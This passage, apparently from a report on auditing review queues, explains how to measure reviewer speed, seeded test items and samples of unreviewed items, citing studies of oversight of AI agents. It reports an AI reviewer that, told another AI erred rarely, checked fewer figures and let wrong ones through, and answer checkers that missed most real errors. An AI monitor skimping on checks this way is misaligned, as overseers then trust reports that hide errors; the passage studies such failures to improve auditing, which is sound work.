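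Time per review is most useful for finding impossibly fast reviews, such as 1.2 seconds for a medical claim. Longer times are hard to interpret. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display of an AI agent's work. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Speed can also come from misplaced trust. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check business briefs written by another AI. When Lijo told the reviewer that the writer made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when given the true error rate. Judged only by the time saved, this would have looked like an improvement, though people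 may react differently from the AI reviewer.

Seeded items are planted test cases like those described earlier. *Airport Passenger Screening* describes a system for US airports that puts images of threat objects on X-ray screens during real inspections and records whether the operator notices them. The results are only useful if they are complete, because the national average will look too good if the airports with the worst results don't submit them. In 2016 GAO, the US government's audit office, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration make sure airports submitted all their results.

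Planted errors can also be unrealistic. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested software that checks AI-generated answers to database questions. The software held back 70 to 100 percent of planted errors, depending on the type, but only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers the model had actually produced. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in research papers, warns that nobody knows how closely they resemble natural ones. An auditor of a review queue could reduce this problem by reusing real mistakes that earlier reviewers missed. The auditor should also replace the items regularly so that staff don't learn to recognise them.

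Combining the measures can reveal errors that no single measure would show. In the example above, where unreviewed actions go ahead, reviewers overturn 126 of 600 decisions, or 21 percent. Applying that rate to the 400 unreviewed actions gives an estimate of 84 harmful ones, but the real number is 120. If seeded items show that reviewers catch 70 percent of harmful actions, the auditor can divide 21 by 0.7 and get the true rate of 30 percent. But if the seeded items are too easy and reviewers catch 90 percent of them, the estimate is only 23 percent.

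However, the expired items may differ from the reviewed ones, as with Meta's timed-out posts, so the auditor also needs a random sample of the expired items. If 30 of 100 sampled items are harmful, the total number of harmful items among the 400 that expired is probably between about 90 and 150. U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests were similar, but they covered transactions that had never entered the queue.

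The people who check the sample need more time or skill than ordinary reviewers. If they also miss 30 percent of harmful actions, they will find about 21 in the sample and repeat the underestimate of 84. They should record their judgement before they see the model's. The auditor should choose the sample, because a manager could leave out embarrassing cases. The organisation also has to keep expired items long enough for someone to examine them.

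Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that the error rate is low. By the standard rule that Lijo uses, if a random sample of 300 items contains no errors, we can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. Finding none in 20 items only rules out rates above about 14 percent, so if 10,000 items expire each month, more than 1,000 of them could still have the wrong outcome.
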